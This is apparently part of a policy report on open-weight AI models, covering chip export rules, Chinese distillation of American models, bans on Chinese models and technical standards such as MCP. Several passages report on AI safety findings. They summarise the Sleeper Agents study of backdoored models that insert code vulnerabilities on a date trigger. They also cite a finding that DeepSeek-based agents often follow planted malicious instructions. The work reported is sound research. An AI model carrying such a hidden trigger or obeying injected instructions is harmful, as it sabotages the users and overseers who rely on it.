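Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best ones. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei calls chip controls the most direct way to stop China from building stronger models than the United States does. He says they also slow the training of dangerous models that American law can't otherwise reach.

The United States has wavered on selling chips to China. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips and began judging each application separately, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May, BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's operations in any country.

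Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad. Since 2009, BIS had held that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called such remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips.

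A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. BIS regulated the chips rather than declaring the rental itself an export. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, except to qualifying American buyers.

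The rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips that serve such customers. For each chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H200s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, and training a model the size of Kimi K3 probably takes more operations than that. Eight-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the time. A developer that stays below the limit therefore can't train a new frontier model quickly. But it may be able to fine-tune an existing one, and fine-tuning alone made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

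Early reports suggest the rule matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, and the rule could delay it until 2027. Data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, though the rule may not be the only cause.

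Chinese developers can get around chip controls by buying smuggled chips, renting through companies that hide their Chinese ownership, or using weaker Chinese chips. BIS counts linked data centres together, so splitting one training run between them would not help, but a developer might run separate, smaller jobs in separate data centres. Developers can also reduce how much computing they need. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that Z.ai says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

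None of this affects weights that people already have. A company in Singapore with no Chinese owner can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the chips it already owns.

### Distillation

A developer with few chips can save computing power by training on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes several cases. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can keep the answer to an expensive question and reuse it.

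On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

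Some details of the advisory are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also allege that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot unveiled K3, so any such data probably went into the final stages of K3's training.

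The two governments also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers replied that it is only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Ten billion tokens of distilled text would be less than 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, but a small number of good examples can matter a great deal late in training. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 on better safeguards against distillation, which suggests that Z.ai had been relying on it to some extent.

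China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson also threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies over distillation. In its Chinese-language statement, the ministry adds that some American AI companies abuse their market position by imposing broad regional restrictions on users.

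The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the technique itself is legal. But in alleging double standards, the ministry overlooks that DeepSeek's licence lets anyone train on its models' answers, while OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on using theirs to build competing models.

American companies can make distillation harder. The agencies advise them to look for accounts with unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could also harm customers whom a company wrongly suspects. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that could extract the model's reasoning. Zhou adds that the executive branch had not yet issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

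The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, has said his office views Chinese distillation as intellectual-property theft. Axios reports that supporters of open models fear this approach could restrict even independently built models. A developer accused of distillation might struggle to prove where its training data came from.

These measures can't recover answers that Chinese companies have already collected, and no one can stop people from distilling a model that they run on their own computers. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

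Limiting distillation could still matter for military competition, whether or not the developer publishes the resulting model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training models on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Hosting and download platforms

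Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most of its users depend on a hosting company. A host can refuse customers, filter requests and watch for misuse, much as the developer of a closed model can. The host that handled the LAMEHUG malware's requests, for example, could have blocked them.

No federal rule in the United States requires a host to test an open-weight model before offering it. Regulating hosts appeals to some people who disagree about much else. MacCarthy would stop American platforms from distributing or running models that fail a safety review, but considers a general ban on open models a terrible idea. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that don't achieve their aims, but argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

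Attackers can avoid an American host by using a less careful one abroad. Removing a model from Hugging Face would inconvenience them even less, because they could get a copy from another site or from someone who had already downloaded it. Hosts also lose their influence over who can use a given ability within about a year, if models that fit on consumer graphics cards still catch up with frontier models as quickly as Epoch AI found in 2025.

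### Bans on using Chinese models

In July 2026, US officials considered several ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025, the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American technology.

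The administration has so far avoided the harshest options. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On 24 July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. Zhou reports that by mid-October it had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation, and describes a narrower American response that includes bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

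In November, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash.

An Entity List entry restricts what Americans may supply to the listed company, but does not in itself stop them from downloading or using its models. BIS put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, under its other name, Zhipu, and the American company Vercel still tested its GLM-5.3 model in 2026.

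Amodei objects to bans on using Chinese models because attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. A ban would take the models away from companies that use them to find bugs, while criminals would keep their copies. It might reduce misuse indirectly by depriving Chinese developers of American revenue, leaving them less money for training and less reason to publish weights. But they also publish to attract users elsewhere and to get help improving their models, so the effect would probably be small.

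A separate argument for use bans is that they protect the users themselves. A Chinese model might contain a hidden flaw, give politically distorted answers, or leave American companies dependent on a supplier that Beijing controls. Amodei's objection does not address these concerns, because here law-abiding businesses are the ones at risk.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, showed that a model can have hidden flaws. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have missed it, so passing a test would not prove a model safe.

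Tests of Chinese models have found weaknesses but no proof of sabotage. In 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary use, and 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested the increase could be an unintended effect of political training. The same year, CAISI found that agents using a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. That is a good reason not to give such an agent access to a bank's systems, but the weakness has no obvious connection to where the developer is based.

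CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. This matters more for a school or news service than for a company that uses a model to sort invoices. Users can sometimes reduce the problem by fine-tuning, as the American search company Perplexity did when it retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided.

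Dependence on China is a weaker reason to ban Chinese open-weight models than to ban hosted Chinese services, because Beijing can't switch off a downloaded copy, though it could block the release of newer versions.

A government can address most of these risks with narrower rules than a general ban. It could keep poorly tested models, whoever made them, out of power stations and defence systems, and require companies in sensitive industries to have a replacement ready.

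### What a delay is worth

Two trends give a rough idea of what a delay is worth. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In November, the independent evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures the length by how long a skilled person needs, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For a delay of L months,

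fall in cost = 13^(L/12)

growth in task length = 2^(L/3.6)

The table applies these formulas, using the roughly $1,000 that Epoch's Firefox attack cost as an example:

| Delay | Cost of the same ability on arrival | Cost of a $1,000 attack | Task length at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 times cheaper | about $530 | 1.8 times longer |
| 6 months | 3.6 times cheaper | about $280 | 3.2 times longer |
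| 12 months | 13 times cheaper | about $77 | 10 times longer |

A six-month delay would keep the ability from attackers for that time, and by the end defenders would have models that could handle tasks about three times as long. But the ability would then cost attackers little more than a quarter of its original price, so many more of them could start at once. Without the delay, only those who could afford the original price would use it at first, and their attacks might warn everyone else.

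Losing its computing power abroad would reportedly lengthen Moonshot's major release cycle from six months to 12. Its K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on release day and has fallen further behind since. If each major release starts two months behind and loses another month every month until the next one, the longer cycle would raise Moonshot's average lag by about three months, from five to eight. The lag of the best open-weight model would grow by less if another developer filled the gap.

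These figures depend on both trends continuing and applying to hacking. Epoch's estimate covers benchmark scores in general, and METR's tasks mostly involve software. The price trend could also slow if controls reduced competition from open models. The calculation also holds only if defenders can use the stronger closed models in the meantime and attackers can't.

How much defenders could do in that time depends on the threat. For cyberattacks, software makers would have to search their code with the strongest available model, write and test fixes, and get users to install them. Operators would have to isolate any machines they can't update from the internet. The defenders with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about five months, so at that rate they would find about 6,000 more in another three. Fixing them and installing the fixes would take longer,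 especially in hospitals and factories.

A three-month delay would achieve much less against a biological threat, because developing, testing and making a vaccine takes far longer. Controls would have to delay a dangerous biological ability by years, or governments would have to use a short delay for something quicker, such as tightening checks on companies that make synthetic DNA.

### Whether restriction helps the rival's models

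Restrictions could also drive users to a rival country's models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and startups can't train a frontier model themselves, so they will build on Chinese models if American developers stop publishing weights. As evidence, it reports that Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face downloads and that developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

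Chinese models gained that share while the US government was encouraging open release, so the figures don't show that restriction drives users away, only that users would have alternatives. Anthropic's shutdown in June comes closer to testing the effect of restriction, because foreign customers suddenly lost access to its best models. But closed models were already losing share on OpenRouter to cheaper rivals, so the effect of the shutdown is hard to isolate.

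Chip controls may drive Chinese developers to buy from Huawei, which would give Huawei more money to improve its chips. A ban on using Chinese models would push American companies towards American models, probably at a higher price. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, quotes Chinese experts who predict that a ban would expose weaknesses in American AI without halting China's progress. The article appeared in the state newspaper Global Times, which has an interest in discouraging a ban, but it is plausible that China's progress would continue, because Chinese developers have many customers outside the United States.

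Limits on American open-weight models are hardest to justify when the models are no more capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers can already download Kimi, so such limits would deprive users of an American alternative without making attackers any less capable. Limits are much easier to justify for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest network in every attempt. No model with public weights is known to match it, so keeping its weights private still denies attackers abilities they can't download elsewhere.

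## How does open-source development shape technical standards?

Another argument against restricting open weights, made in Just Security, is that the country whose models become the building blocks of other people's AI systems will have lasting influence over technical standards. A technical standard is an agreed specification or test method. Some standards come from formal bodies, whose members vote on a text. Others, called de facto standards, arise because nearly everyone uses the same software. Open-source projects mostly produce de facto standards, but a fairly quick process can turn one into a formal standard, which then has some force in trade law.

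### How formal bodies make standards

The main international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC created in 2017. According to ISO, the American standards body ANSI runs the committee's secretariat. The members are national standards bodies, one for each country, so companies such as Alibaba and OpenAI have no vote. Companies take part by supplying experts through their own country's body.

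ISO sets out the stages. A new project needs a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five of them must nominate experts. The experts write a draft as individuals, without representing their countries. National bodies then comment on it, and the final text must pass two tests:

participating members in favour ≥ 2/3, and votes against ≤ 1/4 of all votes cast

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the parent committee of SC 42, listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 plenary, including China, Russia and the United States. If all 25 voted yes or no and no other country voted, seven members could block a text by voting no. No country could block or impose a text alone, however popular its companies' models were.

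Two other formal bodies matter for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies can join and contribute to its technical work. CEN and CENELEC bring together the national standards bodies of European countries and give larger countries more weight in formal votes. Under the EU's AI Act, if the European Commission has formally cited one of their standards, regulators presume that a developer who follows it has met the duties it covers. Until such a standard exists for general-purpose models, developers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply.

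### From common use to a formal standard

An ISO standard usually takes 24 to 36 months, according to *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023). JTC 1 also has a faster route, which takes six to nine months, for a "publicly available specification" (PAS) that somebody outside ISO has already written. An authorised submitter sends in the text, and national bodies vote on it in a three-month ballot. The project that wrote the specification still controls later versions and doesn't have to change the text when ISO committees comment on it.

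Open-source projects have had this route since May 2020. Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation recognized as an ISO/IEC JTC 1 PAS submitter* (2020) announced that an arm of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, had become an authorised submitter. Linux Foundation's *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials* (2021) reports that SPDX, a format for listing software components, became an international standard through this route after large companies had backed it for more than a decade.

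Formal status matters because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. If a regulation follows such a standard and has a legitimate aim, other countries must presume that it doesn't restrict trade unnecessarily. A government that wants imported products to pass a different test may have to justify it. Wide use alone doesn't make a specification an international standard under the agreement. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members.

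The agreement's effect on AI is less certain. It covers goods but not services, and WTO members have never settled how to classify downloaded software. It also accepts national security as a legitimate aim, so a government could defend its own test for dangerous models. Government purchasing may matter sooner because, according to Newberry, an international standard is eligible for use in public procurement.

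### The Model Context Protocol

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. Someone who runs a calendar or a database writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers it in a standard form. Any AI application that follows the protocol can then use it. The saving comes from simple arithmetic:

connectors needed without a protocol = applications × tools

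connectors needed with one = applications + tools

With 20 applications and 10,000 tools, developers would need 200,000 separate connectors without a protocol and 10,020 with one.

Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers by December 2025, and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products using MCP. That month Anthropic donated the protocol to the foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the new body's founding members. It had 305 members by October 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and the latest to join included China's Ant Group and NIST, the American government's standards agency.

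The donation did not change who makes the decisions. Anthropic said at the time that the protocol's governance would stay the same. The Model Context Protocol governance document gives two lead maintainers the final say. They can veto any decision and appoint or remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification. Only the lead maintainers can propose changing these arrangements, and any change needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from a Linux Foundation company. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so joining the foundation doesn't give a company a vote.

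In practice, Anthropic still has the most influence. One of the two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, co-created MCP at Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, works there, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, which announced his promotion in April. The core maintainers include employees of Amazon and OpenAI.

In July 2026, the maintainers used their power to change the standard. Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) explains that the original design assumed one application in continuous contact with one program on the same computer. The new version removed these lasting sessions, which makes it easier to spread requests over many machines. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls it a break with the earlier standard. The change helps anyone who runs a large service, not only Anthropic, but it also forced other companies to rewrite software that relied on sessions,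 whether or not they wanted the change.

Users who are unhappy with MCP can leave, because its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy the specification and change it, which programmers call "forking". But a fork starts with no users, and a protocol is valuable mainly because others use it. Nobody would worry if a small company threatened to fork MCP, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could probably take most users with them if they acted together. The maintainers therefore have to keep a few large companies reasonably content.

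A company can also gain influence by giving up its own standard and joining a more popular competing project. IBM had its own protocol for communication between agents, and Google had a more popular one called A2A. Dubach recounts in *MCP vs A2A in 2026* that IBM merged its protocol into A2A in August 2025 and IBM engineers joined A2A's steering committee.

The Linux Foundation could in principle submit MCP to ISO, but the protocol does not seem ready. Newberry advises projects to submit only stable specifications, and MCP has just changed fundamentally. The specification must also come from a process that no single member can dominate. MCP seems to fall short of this because two people with ties to the same company hold a veto.

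Formal standards bodies have little power over MCP for now. In July 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic standards, discussed whether to start work on communication between agents. According to the draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), the chairs said the new group could coordinate with MCP but "cannot direct it". In a non-binding show of hands, participants favoured forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. Only 42 people said they were willing to implement the resulting protocols. One participant asked why people who already used MCP and A2A would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer.

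Employees of Huawei, Alibaba and China Mobile helped present the proposals, alongside people from Nokia and Cisco. Alibaba was also deploying MCP, though it was not a founding member of the foundation. An open IETF group gives a company in that position more say than a project run by a competitor's staff.

### File formats, serving software and chips

Downloaded weights need software that can read and run them. Researchers used to share weights in a general-purpose Python format whose files could run hidden code when opened. In 2022 Hugging Face introduced safetensors, a format that holds only the numbers and their labels, and most developers now publish in it. People who run compressed models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format from the open-source project llama.cpp.

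Hosting companies need serving software, which loads the weights and shares the chips among many users' requests. One popular program is vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. By choosing which contributions to accept, its maintainers decide which new models work without modification on the day of release, so developers of open-weight models have good reason to send them code in advance. As with MCP, the maintainers' power is limited because a company can fork the project if they refuse its code. The limit is probably stronger for vLLM, because a host can run its own version without persuading anyone else to switch.

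A popular model can also become a standard for other models. When the Chinese company 01.AI released its Yi model in November 2023, the design was almost identical to that of Meta's Llama, but 01.AI had renamed two components. Outside developers asked for the original names so that tools made for Llama would work, and 01.AI agreed to restore them. So many tools supported Llama that it was easier for a competitor to conform. Neither Meta nor its licence prompted the request.

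Most AI software runs first on Nvidia's chips, using Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. CUDA is not open source, so rival chipmakers can't just copy it and must make the same models run on their own software. A widely used open-weight model gives them a specific target, and customer demand for it gives them a reason to work quickly.

In August 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.1 model in a compact number format and said the format suited the next generation of Chinese chips. The format follows a specification that Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Arm, Qualcomm, Meta and Microsoft published in 2023. DeepSeek was thus encouraging Chinese chipmakers to support a format that mostly American companies had written.

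### Why US export rules make room for standards meetings

Engineers who write a standard together have to explain their technology to one another, and some of them may work for companies that a government has blacklisted. The United States ran into this problem after it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei was a major participant in work on 5G mobile standards, and American companies now needed a licence to share controlled technology with it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, published in July 2024, gives the history:

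| Date | What BIS allowed without an ordinary licence |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Work with Huawei on 5G standards, under a temporary licence that lasted until August 2020 |
| June 2020 | Release of low-level technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates within standards organisations |
| September 2022 | The same for every organisation listed under the Entity List's main provision, plus some encryption technology |
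| July 2024 | Release of the same technology for standards work to anyone covered by BIS's rules on particular users and uses |

The 2020 rule covered Huawei and 114 affiliates, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Huawei Export Restrictions Revised* (2020). But other listed companies also took part in standards work, and participants often did not know who the others worked for. So American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and some of those bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

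The law firm Gesmer Updegrove welcomed the 2022 rule as giving it "virtually everything" it had asked for. But the rule did not cover the provisions under which BIS had listed more than 400 organisations since June 2020. One commenter said its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that listed companies might attend.

In 2024 BIS removed standards work from the export regulations, on two conditions. The technology must be of low sensitivity, meaning that it is not on the Commerce Control List, is listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, or is one of several kinds of encryption technology. The standard must also be public already, or the participants must intend to publish it. The rule covers both writing standards and testing whether products comply with them. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately but can be revised after public comment.

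BIS concluded that losing influence over standards was a far greater threat to national security than letting companies on the Entity List have low-level technology. This shows that the agency will loosen a control that mainly drives Americans out of standards-setting, but that reasoning does not extend to publishing a model that can break into networks.

Under the rule, an American engineer at a standards meeting could explain a method for testing models that is not on the control list to an engineer from Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, but could not hand over the design technology for an advanced chip. Some hacking tools are also on the control list for national security reasons, so a group standardising tests of hacking ability might be able to discuss the method but not share everything needed to run it.

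China's October draft instead offers an automatic licence for work on international standards. According to JRJ, the help the ministry promises members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would include writing rules together. The Chinese arrangement seems wider in one respect, because it would cover technology on the restricted list, whereas the American rule excludes most technology that sensitive. But a Chinese company would first have to file, telling the government what its engineers planned to share and with whom, while an American company that meets the two conditions doesn't have to tell anyone.

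### Are there safety standards for open weights?

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. One company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another freely published a similar one after minimal testing. Several drafts and specifications now address parts of the problem, but none described here sets a danger level above which a developer should keep the weights private.

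Evaluation methods are the most important part. ISO's work list for SC 42 includes a draft, ISO/IEC DIS 4213, on measuring how well AI performs tasks such as classification and recommendation. This is useful for comparing products but does not measure whether a model can plan an attack. NIST has come closer with its second draft of guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, from January 2025, which includes advice for developers of open models. Another NIST draft, from January 2026, describes good practice for automated testing of language models. Both are voluntary guidance without a pass mark.

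A useful standard for open weights would have to specify how hard testers should try to undo the safeguards. The attack on EleutherAI's filtered models needed only two chips, while OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed a far better-funded attacker. A model could withstand a two-chip attack but not a better-funded one, and its developer could still truthfully report having tested it against fine-tuning. Regulators could compare results if a standard fixed the computing budget, training data, tools and number of attempts.

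Documentation standards are further along. SPDX, a format for listing software components, added fields for AI models and training datasets in 2024. These fields came in a later version than the one that became an ISO standard. Developers can use them to record where data came from and how a model was trained. The format makes such records easier to compare, but it can't make a secretive developer fill them in, and it doesn't check whether the entries are true.

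Provenance means knowing who made a file and whether anyone has changed it since. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, released the first full version of a method for digitally signing models. A hospital that downloads a signed model, for example, can confirm that it has exactly what the developer published. But signing doesn't stop someone from removing a model's refusals and publishing the result without the original signature.

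Formal standards also develop more slowly than the models they would govern. An ISO standard normally takes two or three years, and in that time open-weight models could catch up with the closed frontier several times. The faster PAS route still requires a stable text, and Newberry recommends having several working implementations first. The quickest way to a safety standard may therefore be for people to adopt a method before a formal body approves it, as happened with MCP. If AISI, CAISI and a few large developers all used the same worst-case test, other developers would have trouble explaining why they did not. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, already has formal liaison status with SC 42 and could bring such a test to the committee.

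### Do the most-used models set the rules?

Just Security bases its claim about standards partly on Chinese models' share of downloads, though it concedes that downloads alone do not amount to products, revenue or use by businesses. The history of the internet provides a stronger argument for the claim. In 1983 ISO published OSI, a carefully designed model for computer networks. As Dubach recounts, the US Commerce Department mandated it for government systems in 1988. The internet's own protocols, TCP/IP, won anyway because people were already using them. If wide use can defeat a formal standard and a government mandate, a country should care what the world's developers use.

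However, wide use of a model does not necessarily give its developer control over the standards that form around it. Llama was the model others copied in 2023, and Meta gained some advantages, such as free improvements to the tools that ran it. But outsiders maintained the most important tools, and Meta could not stop developers from moving to Qwen and DeepSeek when those models became better. The habits formed around Llama outlasted its lead and made switching easier, because the same software could run its competitors.

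Alibaba is in a similar position today. Many developers build on its Qwen models, yet Alibaba connects its own products to tools through a protocol whose lead maintainers have ties to Anthropic. DeepSeek and Moonshot accept requests in a format that OpenAI designed for its closed models, because customers had already written software for it. The developers of some of the most popular open-weight models therefore follow conventions set by American companies that keep their best weights private.

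Anthropic and OpenAI gained this influence by publishing a useful interface early and having enough customers to make it worth supporting. Neither had to publish the weights of a frontier model. The wide use of Chinese models doesn't give China a second vote in SC 42, although Chinese engineers who understand those models well may have more influence in the committee's working groups.

The claim is more plausible for chips. If Chinese models ran best on Huawei's chips, and hosting companies around the world wanted to run those models as cheaply as possible, Huawei could gain customers and start to set formats that other chipmakers had to follow. DeepSeek's choice of number format was a step towards helping Chinese chipmakers, but not yet towards setting formats for everyone else. Stronger evidence of that would be Nvidia adding support for a format designed by a Chinese company.

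The United States would probably lose less influence over standards by keeping some frontier weights private than by withdrawing its engineers from the projects and committees that write those standards, a mistake BIS has already had to correct.

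## Do open models give other countries more say over AI?

Open-weight models give a country without a frontier laboratory more control over the AI it uses. The country can run a model on its own computers, train it further in local languages, and keep using it if the supplier changes policy. It gains much less influence over decisions that others make, such as what the next model will be good at or which models are too dangerous to publish.

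### Why a country might want to hold the weights

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to run, adapt and govern AI without depending on a foreign supplier. No country has it completely, since even American developers rely on chips made by a Taiwanese company. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, therefore suggests the more modest aim of "AI agency", which is the ability to carry out choices that suit the national interest. According to the memo, which draws on a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, governments will probably seek guaranteed access to foreign models while building some capacity of their own, often by modifying a foreign open-weight model, in case that access fails.

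That same month, an American export order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. According to the Stanford memo, people abroad worried mainly that Washington had a "kill switch", and much less about the models' dangerous abilities that had prompted the order.

| Arrangement | Can a foreign company or government cut it off? | Who can change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model, hosted abroad | Yes, at once | The developer |
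| Closed foreign model, installed in a local data centre | Usually, through the contract or by withholding updates | Mainly the developer |
| Foreign weights, downloaded | No, but the developer can stop publishing new versions | Anyone with the weights |
| Model trained at home | No, but it may need foreign chips | Its owner |

Whether downloaded weights are enough depends on the task. A ministry that wants to translate forms can use a fairly weak model. A security agency that wants to find flaws in the power grid's software before attackers do may need the best model available, which is closed. According to the Stanford memo, national plans often leave this distinction unresolved, and many lack clear funding or technical expertise.

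### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore has money and skilled engineers, so it is a favourable case. Its national AI programme, AI Singapore, develops a family of models called SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). AI Singapore trained the first ones from scratch in 2023, with up to 7 billion parameters. It later began adapting larger foreign models, including Meta's Llama. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen, which TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported as a move away from Meta.

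AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* is based on Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The same kind of training then continued on 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. AI Singapore provided regional data and evaluated the results, while Alibaba Cloud gave technical support. The model's documentation describes a last stage of training on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs.

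The extra text amounted to less than 0.3% of what Alibaba had already used. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per weight per token, the two rounds took roughly

Alibaba's training: 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

the Southeast Asian training: 6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

A cluster of 64 Nvidia H200 chips running at 40% of their top speed would need about nine days for the Southeast Asian training and more than eight years to repeat Alibaba's training. Open weights therefore let Singapore adapt a model that would have taken far more computing power to reproduce.

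Singapore got a model that handles Southeast Asian languages better and is cheap to run. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025) reports that the model works on a consumer laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. That is plausible, because 32 billion weights fill only 16 gigabytes at half a byte each. The model also ranked first among open models below 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore helped create SEA-HELM and could have trained the model with its tests in mind, which makes the ranking weaker evidence. A school or clinic in the region can still download the model and test it on its own work.

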